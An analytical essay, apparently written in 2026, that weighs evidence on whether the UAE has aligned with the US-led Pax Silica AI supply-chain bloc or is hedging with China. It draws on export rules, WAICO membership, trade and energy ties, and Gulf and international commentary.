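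He has been just as direct about Pax Silica's purpose. Gizmodo quotes him telling Politico that countries with aligned economic security policies could "basically block China's Belt and Road Initiative", Beijing's programme of building infrastructure abroad. They would deny China the chance to buy ports, highways and logistics corridors. The UAE did poorly by that standard at the outset, because the Chinese state shipping company COSCO has a 35-year concession for a container terminal at Abu Dhabi's main port.

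Outside analysts mostly agree that Pax Silica is aimed at China. Christopher Cytera, a technology executive writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, calls China the implicit target and cites the choice of members as evidence. Early in 2026, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan were not full members, though each matters more to chipmaking than Singapore or Israel, neither of which controls a bottleneck in AI. Cytera concludes that Washington picked countries whose foreign and security policies matched its own, including the UAE, which he wrongly counted as a founder. His argument weakened in June, when Germany, the Netherlands and the EU joined.

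Some critics think the initiative is aimed at America's partners as much as at China. Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts (2026), in *Pax Silica*, present it as an American attempt to regain control over the world's AI ecosystem. They wrote for the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, which has links to the Hungarian state but says its publications aren't government policy. On this reading, members depend on the United States but don't have to oppose China. That dependence still supports the case that the UAE has aligned itself with the American bloc.

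The best objection to the first premise is that American policy makes the bloc leaky. Washington asks partners to coordinate their export controls and investment screening, but it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, an older but still powerful chip, in return for a 25% fee. Cytera quotes Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, who sums this up as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington."

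The United States still withholds its best chips from Chinese companies, and in November it restricted their remote access to such chips too. These restrictions come from American export law, which would apply in Abu Dhabi even without Pax Silica. Pax Silica is aimed at China, but it is not a full bloc by itself, because it encourages members to rely on one another but leaves most restrictions to national rules.

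### How Beijing has reacted

Chinese officials also treat the initiative as a bloc, though they usually avoid naming it. At a press conference on June 5, 2026, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning answered a question about bloc confrontation in technology by saying that AI "should not be owned by major countries". She presented WAICO as part of an effort to build an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI.

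The criticism became more specific as the United States added projects. In September, reporters asked about the American plan to check cargo in Panama, which some media had described as part of a technology blockade of China. Guo Jiakun, another spokesman, replied that exclusive groupings and geopolitical calculations would not help Latin America or the rest of the Global South, according to *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua.

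On 16 November, within a day of the San Francisco Declaration, a reporter asked Mao Ning whether it would affect the coming meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. The Chinese news site Jiemian (2026) reported that she answered that AI is the common wealth of all humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines in it or form closed, exclusive circles.

State media went further a week later. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, argued that the ten governments were attaching political conditions to technological cooperation, and that cutting China out would raise costs, slow development and deprive other countries' companies of the Chinese market. It also called the declaration's principles "feeble", citing Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, which had pointed out in January that Pax Silica had no means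 of implementation. The two complaints don't fit together very well, because principles too weak to change anything can't do much harm to supply chains.

These statements support the first premise, since Beijing evidently thinks the group is directed against it, but not the conclusion about the UAE. Chinese officials aimed their criticism at Washington, and Beijing is not known to have punished the UAE for signing. It has punished governments that it thought had turned against it, as when it blocked Australian barley and wine in 2020. China may be trying not to push a friendly government further away. But Science and Technology Daily also cited a September report by the Washington think tank CSIS, which found that many middle powers were not choosing sides in the debate over AI rules and were "joining everything".

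### Was the signature a choice of side?

If middle powers join every initiative, the UAE's signature in January was not much of a choice between blocs. The US State Department seems to have had the same worry. In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement on AI opportunity in June, including the members of Pax Silica. According to the Reuters report, which The Jerusalem Post carried, officials wrote that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", and that a country could not combine it with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

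The draft did not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". Countries that joined Beijing's framework would lose their place in the American one. Stanciuc (2026) argues in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* that this turned Pax Silica into a loyalty test. Members would get access to shared AI investments and countries that joined both sides would be shut out, so Washington would see even neutrality as defection.

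The UAE passed the test as it stood in August. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, so the UAE, a Pax Silica member, was not publicly a member of WAICO.

But the officials drafted their letter about seven months after the UAE signed, so it can't have changed what the UAE agreed to in January, which was a non-binding text with no such condition. The officials would also have had little need to explain that the signature was a commitment if the signatories had already been treating it as one. It was also unclear whether they would send the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when it would be sent or whether anyone would amend it first.

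The UAE's second signature is stronger evidence than its first that it has chosen the American bloc. By the San Francisco meeting in November, it had had three months to learn how some American officials understood membership. It could easily have waited, as most of Pax Silica's 26 members did. Instead it was one of the first ten governments to sign the San Francisco Declaration, which described them as "aligned partners". The declaration is not known to forbid joining a Chinese organisation, so signing it was not an exclusive promise, but it suggests that avoiding the appearance of choosing was not the UAE's main aim.

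### What Gulf writers say the UAE joined

From the start, Emirati newspapers described the move as entry into a bloc. The National used "US-led bloc" in the first sentence of its report on the signing. The paper belongs to a media group owned by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the country's vice-president and the president's brother, so its editors are unlikely to have used a word the leadership disliked.

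A few days later, Gulf News, a privately owned daily in Dubai, published a fuller account. Varghese (2026) wrote in *Pax Silica* that the initiative created a "tech-aligned zone". He wrote that Washington wants to keep an 18-month lead over its rivals, and that members get preferred access to advanced chips, the most capable AI systems and chipmaking tools, while everyone else faces tighter controls. In his account, members would also align their export rules, and the UAE would take part in planning the world's AI infrastructure as a supplier of energy and capital, no longer just a buyer.

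Varghese's article is better evidence of how the Emirati press understood the bargain than of its terms. Qatar also signed, and its buyers still need licences for advanced chips, so access does not work as he describes and signing is a less consequential choice than his account implies. He was also writing in a hurry about something new. He counted nine signatories but listed ten, including the Netherlands, which had not signed.

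Nofer Rammoul (2026) made the most thoughtful Emirati version of this case after the San Francisco Declaration, in an Arabic column for Al Bayan, a newspaper owned by the Dubai government's media company. Its headline calls Pax Silica the alliance redrawing the map of power. Rammoul begins with the 1945 San Francisco conference that drafted the United Nations Charter, then turns to the initiative's name. Historians used "Pax Romana" and "Pax Americana" for periods of stability that depended on a dominant power, and Rammoul presents Pax Silica as an American attempt to build a similar order for technology with partners of its choosing.

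Rammoul thinks the UAE gains a say in that order's rules. The participating countries still have to negotiate which technologies deserve protection and on what conditions equipment, knowledge and capital may move between countries. Governments that help make the technology will help write these conditions. This is a plausible reason to join a bloc, whatever the declaration's legal force, and it explains why the UAE might want to sign early. But Rammoul doesn't claim that the UAE has dropped its Chinese suppliers, and someone who wanted it to keep them could accept nearly everything in the column.

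In *Progress or Constraint?*, a column for a Gulf trade magazine on corporate technology, Ben Leich agrees that the UAE has aligned itself with Washington. But he thinks a digital future shaped by American priorities and regulations conflicts with the country's wish for technological sovereignty.

Uri Gabai, an Israeli specialist in innovation policy, argued in an article republished by WITA, an American trade association, that joining Pax Silica means accepting American assumptions about how fast to deploy AI and "who sets the rules". He was explaining in March why the EU had stayed out, but three months later it joined and kept its own AI regulation. The UAE could also join while keeping its own rules. Signing alone therefore doesn't seem to commit a country to American assumptions, though Gabai's claim may hold for one that also needs American chips.

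### How far the UAE relies on American suppliers

Several writers base the case for alignment on equipment. i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026), from an Israeli broadcaster, explains that the UAE wants to build the infrastructure that runs the most advanced models and chips, rather than try to match the United States in making them. ORF Middle East, the Dubai arm of an Indian think tank, places the UAE in the American bloc as a "critical node". It contrasts the American strategy of expanding through allies with a Chinese strategy of building every layer at home.

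In an essay on Nvidia in the Gulf for Phenomenal World (2026), Colin Powers writes that for two decades Gulf states mostly sent money to American technology companies, and that they now also host those companies' infrastructure. Powers calls this a major bet by Abu Dhabi on American AI. A data centre full of Nvidia processors commits its owner for years, so this bet is harder to reverse than an investment in shares.

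The facts largely support these writers, since the Abu Dhabi campus will depend on American chips and operators, and G42 relies on Microsoft's cloud. The strongest models are also American, and the UAE's dependence on them may be growing. Axios reported that the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Washington could now withhold a model as well as the chips to run it. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, told Axios it was "too early to tell" what such decisions would mean for his country.

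Members of a bloc rely on one another, so what the UAE supplies also matters. Besides money, land and power, it has begun to provide minerals. In October 2025, before Pax Silica existed, investors set up a critical minerals consortium led by the American firm Orion, with initial commitments of $1.8 billion. According to Rammoul, $600 million of this came from ADQ, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, and the US government's development finance agency also took part. The UAE and the United States have since agreed to cooperate on securing critical minerals, drawing on the UAE's strategic stockpile and on storage and industrial demand in the United States.

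Rammoul explains why Washington would value this. In 2024 China refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets and made 94% of the strongest permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. Emirati companies also run ports around the world that could handle such materials and finished servers. The UAE is therefore more than a customer of the American side, which supports the view that it has chosen the American bloc. However, a consortium of this size won't replace Chinese refining soon.

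The main objection is that the premise leaves out the layers where China is strong. The Week (2026) points to Huawei's phone networks in the region and to Chinese open-weight models, which a Gulf government can download without an American licence. The phone networks don't refute the premise, because it is only about the most advanced layers. The models are a better objection, since the best Chinese ones are only some months behind their American rivals. An Emirati developer that uses one also depends on both countries.

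Washington may be trying to change this. In October 2026 Alhurra, an Arabic news outlet long funded by the US government, reported that Washington would supply its newest AI chips only if Gulf networks removed Chinese technology. The July 2026 rule contains no such condition, and both Emirati phone operators still use Huawei, so Alhurra more likely described a demand, or the terms that G42 accepted for its data centres. A firm condition for the whole country would be powerful evidence for the alignment case. Alhurra also put Chinese direct investment in the UAE in 2025 at more than $12 billion, which is probably a cumulative total rather than one year's flow.

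### What it would cost to leave

Deals for chips and cloud services bind a partner into "one camp's technology ecosystem", according to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025). Arnaud Bertrand, a French commentator hostile to Pax Silica, agrees. In *The Pax Silica Con* (2026), he calls the initiative a cage that keeps partners dependent on American technology and unable to build their own. The claim that partners cannot build their own is exaggerated in the case of the UAE, since a university in Abu Dhabi has trained a large model from scratch, although it used foreign chips.

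The money already spent would not keep the UAE in the American bloc. Epoch AI estimates that the first gigawatt of the campus will cost $37.9 billion. If the UAE completed it and abandoned it halfway through a five-year working life, it would write off about $19 billion, and probably less, because the buildings and power lines would still be useful. That loss would be painful, but Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds manage well over $1 trillion and could absorb it. Because AI chips age quickly, the UAE could also leave more cheaply by not ordering the next generation.

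Huawei can't make enough AI chips for China, so if the UAE lost access to Nvidia's, it would fall behind within a couple of years however much it was willing to pay. Leaving the American bloc would also risk offending the United States, whose forces help defend the UAE against Iran. If G42 became majority American-owned to keep its place on the list of approved buyers, leaving would be harder still. The fourth premise is therefore sound for now, but it depends on Chinese chipmakers remaining behind.

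Emirati officials are aware of the dependence and want something in return. Sharaf told Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should be included in decisions on technology controls, so that everyone applies similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". In a separate interview, he described the country's goal as "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners. He also argued that the United States needs its technology deployed around the world to keep its position. Nvidia would be a smaller company without foreign buyers, which supports his argument. But the UAE can buy these scarce chips only from the United States, which has many other customers for them.

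American policy could also change. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who welcomes Pax Silica as overdue, doubts that it is wise to make countries choose sides. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), he asks why a government would bet on President Trump's policies when they might not have "staying power".

Even if all four premises hold, a country can depend on another without joining its bloc. In 2021 Germany bought more than half of its gas from Russia because Russia was the cheapest large supplier, and replacing that gas was extremely expensive. Germany was still a NATO member, and its gas purchases did not make it part of a Russian bloc.

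The UAE's case differs because G42 had to remove Huawei's equipment from its data centres and accept American conditions on how it uses the chips it gets from the US. Russia did not require Germany to remove American equipment from its power stations or let Russian officials monitor who used the gas. The American terms involve the kind of sacrifices and restrictions on a rival that a bloc requires, but they apply only to G42 and the chips. The UAE has accepted nothing comparable for its phone networks or its investments.

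### Israel, Qatar and the claim about normalisation

Helberg also linked the Gulf signatures to normalisation, the opening of ordinary diplomatic relations between Israel and Arab states. After Qatar signed in January 2026, The National quoted him as saying that the initiative "effectively fast-tracks diplomatic normalisation" by "bringing Israel and Qatar together under a single US-led framework". The idea is that governments which share supply chains and AI projects will get used to working together, making recognition less politically damaging at home.

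Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) goes further and claims that AI is achieving what decades of diplomacy could not. Its main example is that Israel and Qatar entered the same American-led framework within 48 hours in January. But Israel had signed the Pax Silica Declaration a month before Qatar. Joining the same framework is also weak evidence of diplomatic progress, because both countries have belonged to the United Nations for more than half a century without establishing full diplomatic relations, and the declaration does not oblige signatories to recognise each other. Four months before Qatar signed, Israel bombed a building in Doha in an attempt to kill Hamas leaders.

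Gulf and other Arab writers mostly said little about the claim. The National quoted Helberg without comment. Middle East Online's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* repeated the aim in one sentence and added that shared industrial parks and AI hubs might serve it. Varghese and Rammoul both explain at length what the UAE stands to gain, but neither mentions it. A columnist in Qatar's Gulf Times emphasised that the two Gulf states had signed without alienating China, a large buyer of Qatari gas. The silence is understandable, because after the war in Gaza few Arab governments would want to present a technology agreement to their public as a step towards closer ties with Israel.

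American opinion was also divided over Qatar. Helberg treated its signature as an achievement, but *For Pax Silica, Not All Gulf Partners Are Created Equal* (2026), an article by the think tank FDD in The National Interest, argued that Qatar's record did not justify a place in a trusted AI security coalition. If even supporters of such a coalition don't accept a signature as proof that a country can be trusted, it is weak evidence that the country has aligned with the American bloc.

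The claim is weaker for the UAE, which was already used to working with Israel inside an American framework by 2026. It had normalised relations with Israel in 2020 under the Abraham Accords, which the first Trump administration brokered. This history supports the view that the UAE has long leaned towards Washington in regional politics. But the UAE bought Huawei's 5G equipment throughout those years, and the Hamiltonian Journal, an American foreign policy journal, complains that it "continues to flirt with Beijing" despite its leading part in the accords.

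## The case that the UAE is keeping both options open

The main evidence that the UAE is hedging is that it kept up warm relations with Beijing after joining Pax Silica and trades far more with China than with the United States. But it did not join WAICO, the AI organisation that China founded in July 2026, although any country could. The case that it is hedging is therefore fairly good for trade, energy and diplomacy, but poor for the most advanced layers of AI.

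### Hedging, neutrality and alignment with exceptions

Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a Malaysian political scientist who studies how South-East Asian governments deal with China and the United States, treats hedging between two rivals as a form of insurance. In his account, a hedging government deliberately pursues policies that counteract each other, so that it has a fallback however the rivalry turns out. The drawback is that each rival trusts the country a bit less than it would trust a loyal partner.

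A neutral country stays out of both rivals' security arrangements. The UAE is not neutral, because it hosts American troops and has signed two American-led declarations on technology.

Hedging is hard to distinguish from alignment with exceptions. Japan is an American treaty ally whose largest trading partner is China. It sells car parts to China because the business is profitable, not because it sees China as a replacement for the United States. A hedging country's trade with China would look much the same from outside.

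An aligned country and a hedger tend to differ in how they respond when an ally objects to their ties with its rival. The aligned country usually gives way, perhaps after complaining, while the hedger refuses or gives up as little as it can. A tie also points more to hedging if the country could fall back on it when the ally let it down. A warehouse of Huawei's AI chips, unlike its phone masts, would help the UAE if Nvidia stopped shipping.

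The UAE has yielded to some American objections but not others. In 2021 American officials warned it that a Chinese building site at Abu Dhabi's main port looked like a military facility. The UAE stopped the work but denied that the site was military. The same year it suspended the F-35 talks and kept Huawei in its phone networks. G42 later scrapped its Huawei servers but passed its Chinese shareholdings to a sister company. Stopping the building work is consistent with alignment with the United States, while keeping Huawei could fit a strategy of hedging, and G42's partial steps are compatible with both.

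For the UAE to be hedging, four things must be true. The UAE must still be able to reverse its commitment to the American side, or it would have no second option to keep open. China must offer something the UAE wants. Emirati leaders must intend to avoid a choice, since a country can also end up with ties to both sides by accident. And the two blocs must be open enough for one country to deal with both.

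### Whether the UAE can still change course

The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, so the UAE is formally free to leave at any time. But since January 2026 it has made leaving harder by signing the San Francisco Declaration, taking delivery of Nvidia chips and building more of a campus that needs them. G42 has also discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, which would be harder to undo than signing a declaration.

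The US could also change its policy, which gives the UAE good reason to hedge. G42's approval runs out in April 2027, and BIS could tighten the rest of the July rule at any time. But the UAE does not seem to have found a second chip supplier, because Huawei is the only candidate and can't make enough chips. The case that the UAE is keeping both options open therefore holds for its diplomacy but is weak for its data centres.

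### Trade and energy

China is the UAE's largest trading partner. According to Chinese customs figures, the two countries traded about $100 billion of goods in 2024, up from about $19 billion in 2007. The 2024 total was roughly three times the UAE's goods trade with the United States.

These totals overstate how much the UAE itself depends on China, because many of the Chinese goods that arrive in Dubai are re-exported to Africa or other parts of the Middle East. The UAE earns money as a middleman, and losing this trade would hurt it badly, but phones and furniture passing through a free zone have little to do with AI. The United States also has not asked the UAE to give up the trade, so keeping it is weak evidence of hedging.

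Energy is more relevant because it is a layer of the AI ecosystem. China buys Emirati oil and sells the UAE equipment for generating and storing electricity. In January 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state renewable energy company, picked Chinese suppliers for a solar and battery project. JA Solar and Jinko Solar were to provide 5.2 gigawatts of panels, and CATL was to provide 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries. The project should deliver one gigawatt around the clock, close to what Stargate UAE will need when the data center is complete. The power goes into the Abu Dhabi grid, so Chinese batteries may well supply electricity to American chips at night.

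The UAE gains from buying Chinese solar panels, and no American company could easily match their price. But buying panels makes the UAE less dependent on its supplier than buying chips does. A panel keeps working for about 25 years even if its maker never ships another one, whereas an AI data centre falls behind within a few years without new processors. If Washington cut off the supply of chips, Chinese panels would not replace them.

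### What Emirati leaders tell Beijing

Emirati officials refused to choose sides years before Pax Silica. In November 2022 Anwar Gargash, the president's diplomatic adviser, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that the UAE had no interest in choosing between great powers. He added that its trade was increasingly with the East, while its main security and investment ties were with the West. At the January 2026 signing, Al Hajeri similarly described the country's approach as "balanced".

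The UAE continued to praise both partnerships in 2026. In late June the state news agency, WAM, celebrated closer AI ties with the United States at the Pax Silica summit in a report carried by Gulf News, *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). On 13 July the Chinese state newspaper China Daily published an article by Sultan Al Jaber, the UAE's minister of industry and advanced technology, praising the partnership with China. *A partnership through thick and thin* (2026) opens with a Chinese proverb about a long road testing a horse's strength, and applies it to more than 40 years of relations between the two countries. It appeared three days after the American rule that allowed G42 to receive its chips without a licence took effect.

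In October Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the UAE president's special envoy to China, met Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Beijing. Al Mubarak called China "a trustworthy and reliable partner" and said he hoped to take the two countries' comprehensive strategic partnership to a new level, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets special envoy of UAE president* (2026). The National's *Khaldoon Al Mubarak meets China's Wang Yi to strengthen bilateral ties* (2026) covered the talks similarly for readers in the UAE.

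Al Mubarak also runs Mubadala, which has nearly half of its portfolio in the United States. His responsibility for both relationships illustrates the hedging case well, but the size of Mubadala's American investments also makes him unlikely to put them at risk in his dealings with Beijing.

Two weeks after that meeting, Sheikh Saud bin Saqr Al Qasimi, the ruler of Ras Al Khaimah, finished a six-day working visit to China. Al Bayan's *سعود بن صقر يشهد توقيع اتفاقية و10 مذكرات تفاهم* (2026) reports that he witnessed the signing of one agreement and ten memoranda of understanding between his emirate and Chinese cities. Ras Al Khaimah is one of the smaller emirates and has no part in the AI campus. Memoranda with cities also carry few obligations, so the visit shows little more than that ordinary business with China continued.

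None of this proves that the UAE avoids choosing. Officials flatter their hosts, and Emirati officials in Washington describe their country as "all in on the United States". Leaders of firm American allies visit Beijing too. The results of the meetings are more informative. When the UAE's president went to Beijing in May 2024, the two governments promised closer cooperation on AI. Xinhua's account of the October 2026 meeting covers peace in the Middle East and the partnership in general, but does not mention technology. The omission is only a hint, because short news reports leave things out, but it would fit a policy of cooperating closely with China on everything except advanced AI.

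### BRICS

The UAE joined BRICS in January 2024. The group began with the large emerging economies of Brazil, Russia, India and China, and soon added South Africa. People often describe it as a rival to Western-led institutions. Membership would be good evidence that the UAE is hedging if BRICS were a Chinese bloc.

BRICS is a loose group whose members don't have to buy one another's technology or withhold anything from the United States. India, a founder that holds the chair in 2026, signed both the Pax Silica and the San Francisco declarations. Iran joined on the same day as the UAE and fired missiles and drones at it in 2026. Membership gives the UAE another forum for meeting with China, which would be useful to a country keeping both options open, but India's example suggests that Washington doesn't regard membership as disloyal.

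### WAICO, the organisation the UAE did not join

WAICO is a better test because it deals with AI and China leads it. Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general in attendance. No country had formally announced its membership before then, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026).

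The agreement gives WAICO a council to make decisions and a secretariat to carry them out. SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China, lists WAICO's three priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026): training people and sharing technology with developing countries, matching those that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work on AI governance. SESEC sees a resemblance to the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether members, most of which have limited technology of their own, will in effect adopt Chinese standards.

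The UAE did not sign the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). SESEC's list of all 37 countries that had joined by early August does not include it. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) identifies the eight that signed on 30 and 31 July as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, which together with the 29 founders account for all 37. WAM, the UAE's state news agency, covered the July ceremony by relaying Xinhua's report, which survives in Associated Press of Pakistan's *29 Countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organisation*. WAM would be unlikely to rely on a foreign agency's report if its own government had signed. There is also no sign that the UAE joined in the following months or became an observer, a status that WAICO's council can grant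 to any country.

Three Emirati academics nevertheless spoke favourably of the organisation when Xinhua's Arabic service interviewed them in Abu Dhabi on the day of the signing. Ashraf Khalil Al Mulla of Zayed University thought WAICO could help set common principles for responsible AI and narrow the technology gap between countries. Khaled Shuaib of UAE University expected universities to be among the main beneficiaries, through joint research. Hatem bin Tamim of the Higher Colleges of Technology welcomed the prospect of shared training programmes.

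All three academics work for federal institutions and would probably have been more careful if the government had wanted to keep its distance from WAICO altogether. But Xinhua, as a Chinese state agency, would naturally look for people who liked the idea, and it does not report that any of the three called on the UAE to join.

### What Oman and Kazakhstan did

Oman shows that a Gulf monarchy could join. It was one of the 29 founders and the only member of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies, to sign. Ali Amer Al Shidhani, the undersecretary who signed for Oman, said the country had presented its vision for AI at forums in both East and West (Ameerudheen, 2026, *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*). He expected membership to bring access to the latest AI technology and research. A hedging government would say roughly the same, though Oman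 risks less than the UAE by saying it because it has no five-gigawatt campus that needs American chips.

Kazakhstan, the usual example of a country in both camps, may not have signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister who signed the WAICO agreement, also signed an American text in Washington, but the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* identifies that text as the joint statement on AI opportunity, not the Declaration. If Kazakhstan has signed nothing else, it belongs to WAICO and the wider American circle, and there may be no country that is a full member of both WAICO and Pax Silica. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica that also values its ties with China, is not on WAICO's list.

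| Country | Pax Silica | WAICO | BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Member | No | Member |
| Qatar | Member | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | Invited, status unclear |
| Oman | No | Founder | No |
| India | Member | No | Founder |
| Singapore | Member | No | No |
| Kazakhstan | Signed the AI opportunity statement | Founder | Partner country |

Kazakhstan's two signatures still show that a government can take part in American and Chinese AI initiatives at once. WAICO says any state may join, and the Pax Silica Declaration has no clause against joining other groups. Only American policy makes them exclusive, and that policy was still a draft letter in August 2026. It is also hard to find a country that has suffered for joining WAICO. In November, BIS required chip licences for five countries. Three of them, Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, were WAICO founders, but the other two, Singapore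 and Thailand, had not joined. BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason, which explains the list better than WAICO membership does.

So nothing in the texts barred the UAE from joining, yet it stayed out. This counts against the case that it is hedging, because a hedger would normally accept a membership that was open to it and carried no obligations, as Oman did.

The UAE's absence from WAICO is weaker evidence against hedging than it might seem. About 160 countries had not joined by August, including Saudi Arabia, which has not joined Pax Silica either. WAICO mainly offers help to developing countries, and the UAE is rich enough to buy or build most of what it needs. The timing was also bad. The ceremony took place six days after the July rule came into force, with G42's approval due for renewal in nine months, and few governments would have annoyed Washington that week to gain access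 to training programmes. Iran then joined at the end of the month, which gave the UAE a reason to stay out unrelated to the United States. Still, if the UAE weighed the Chinese invitation mainly by how Washington would react, it was behaving more like an ally than a hedger.

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

The last premise is that the blocs are porous, and the best evidence for this is US policy. On 15 January 2026, the day after the UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration, BIS made it easier to sell some AI chips to China. President Trump had announced the change in December, so the timing was a coincidence, but the United States was still loosening its own controls in the same week that it was recruiting partners in the Gulf.

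The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changes how the bureau reviews applications to send Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance to China. The bureau had applied a "presumption of denial", refusing applications unless the seller could show a very good reason, but now decides case by case. The policy limits the chips' total processing performance (TPP) to 21,000 and also caps their memory speed. An H200 has a TPP of about 16,000, roughly a quarter that of the GB300s going to Abu Dhabi.

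The seller must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips, and that production for China won't take factory capacity away from U.S. orders. In total, it may ship China no more than half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The UAE was reportedly promised 500,000 chips a year, though its chips are much better.

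The rule opened a controlled route for exporting H200s to China, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent that want the chips somewhere else. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Dubai.

BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, but the policy started slowly. Chinese customs reportedly held up H200s in January because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. It is unclear how many have arrived since. BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the policy. However, its November 2026 rule went in the opposite direction by restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, and the chip bills in Congress could narrow the policy further.

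The episode gives the hedging case some support. A country that sees the United States selling AI chips to China for profit has little reason to feel guilty about buying Chinese phone masts, and good reason to suspect that the rules could change again. The episode is much weaker evidence that the UAE can deal with both sides in advanced chips, because Washington decides what China can get from the American bloc, and the UAE has no say in that decision.

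### Commentators who see a hedge

For years, writers have described the Gulf states as hedging. In *Strategic Hedging in the Arabian Peninsula*, a 2018 study for the Royal United Services Institute, the Gulf security specialist Jean-Loup Samaan argued that the monarchies were building ties with Asian powers because they doubted that the United States would stay committed to the region. The study predates the AI boom, so it can't settle what the UAE meant by signing Pax Silica in 2026. But the motive he identified remains, and Gulf leaders might find it more convincing after watching American chip policy change several times in three years.

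*How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026), in the Indian magazine The Week, reaches nearly the same conclusion about AI. It describes the Gulf states as using American investment and Chinese infrastructure together to secure their digital future. According to the article, some Gulf AI companies have turned towards American partners, but the shift is fragile because the Chinese infrastructure and data pipelines are still in operation. In Qatar, the Gulf Times columnist who stressed that the two Gulf signatories had not alienated China made a milder version of this point.

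One reply is that a country can hedge on basic infrastructure and still be aligned with the United States on sensitive technology. The UAE's remaining Chinese equipment is mostly in phone networks and ordinary clouds, while its chips and most sensitive data centres are American. On this view, The Week is wrong to call the shift fragile, because Huawei's masts were already there when G42 changed partners, and G42 has not gone back.

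Supporters of the hedging case could answer that the Chinese engineers, salesmen and officials involved in the lower layers would help the UAE expand the relationship quickly if it needed to. This is a fair point about diplomacy and telecoms, but for AI it depends on whether China can supply what the UAE would be missing. China could already replace American models fairly well, since an Emirati developer could switch to a Chinese open-weight model within weeks if Washington withheld an American one. It could do very little yet to make up for the loss of American chips.

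In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Joshi (2026) offers a different reading based on the experience of India and the UAE. She thinks complete sovereignty in AI is unrealistic for most countries but denies that they must therefore depend on the United States or China. The UAE has put money into alternatives. It trains its own models, and in February 2025 it agreed to invest €30–50 billion in AI in France, including a one-gigawatt campus. Spreading investments among friendly countries protects the UAE against an unfavorable change in US policy without involving China, so the United States would have little reason to object. This doesn't end the UAE's reliance on American chips, however, because Nvidia is a partner in the French campus too.
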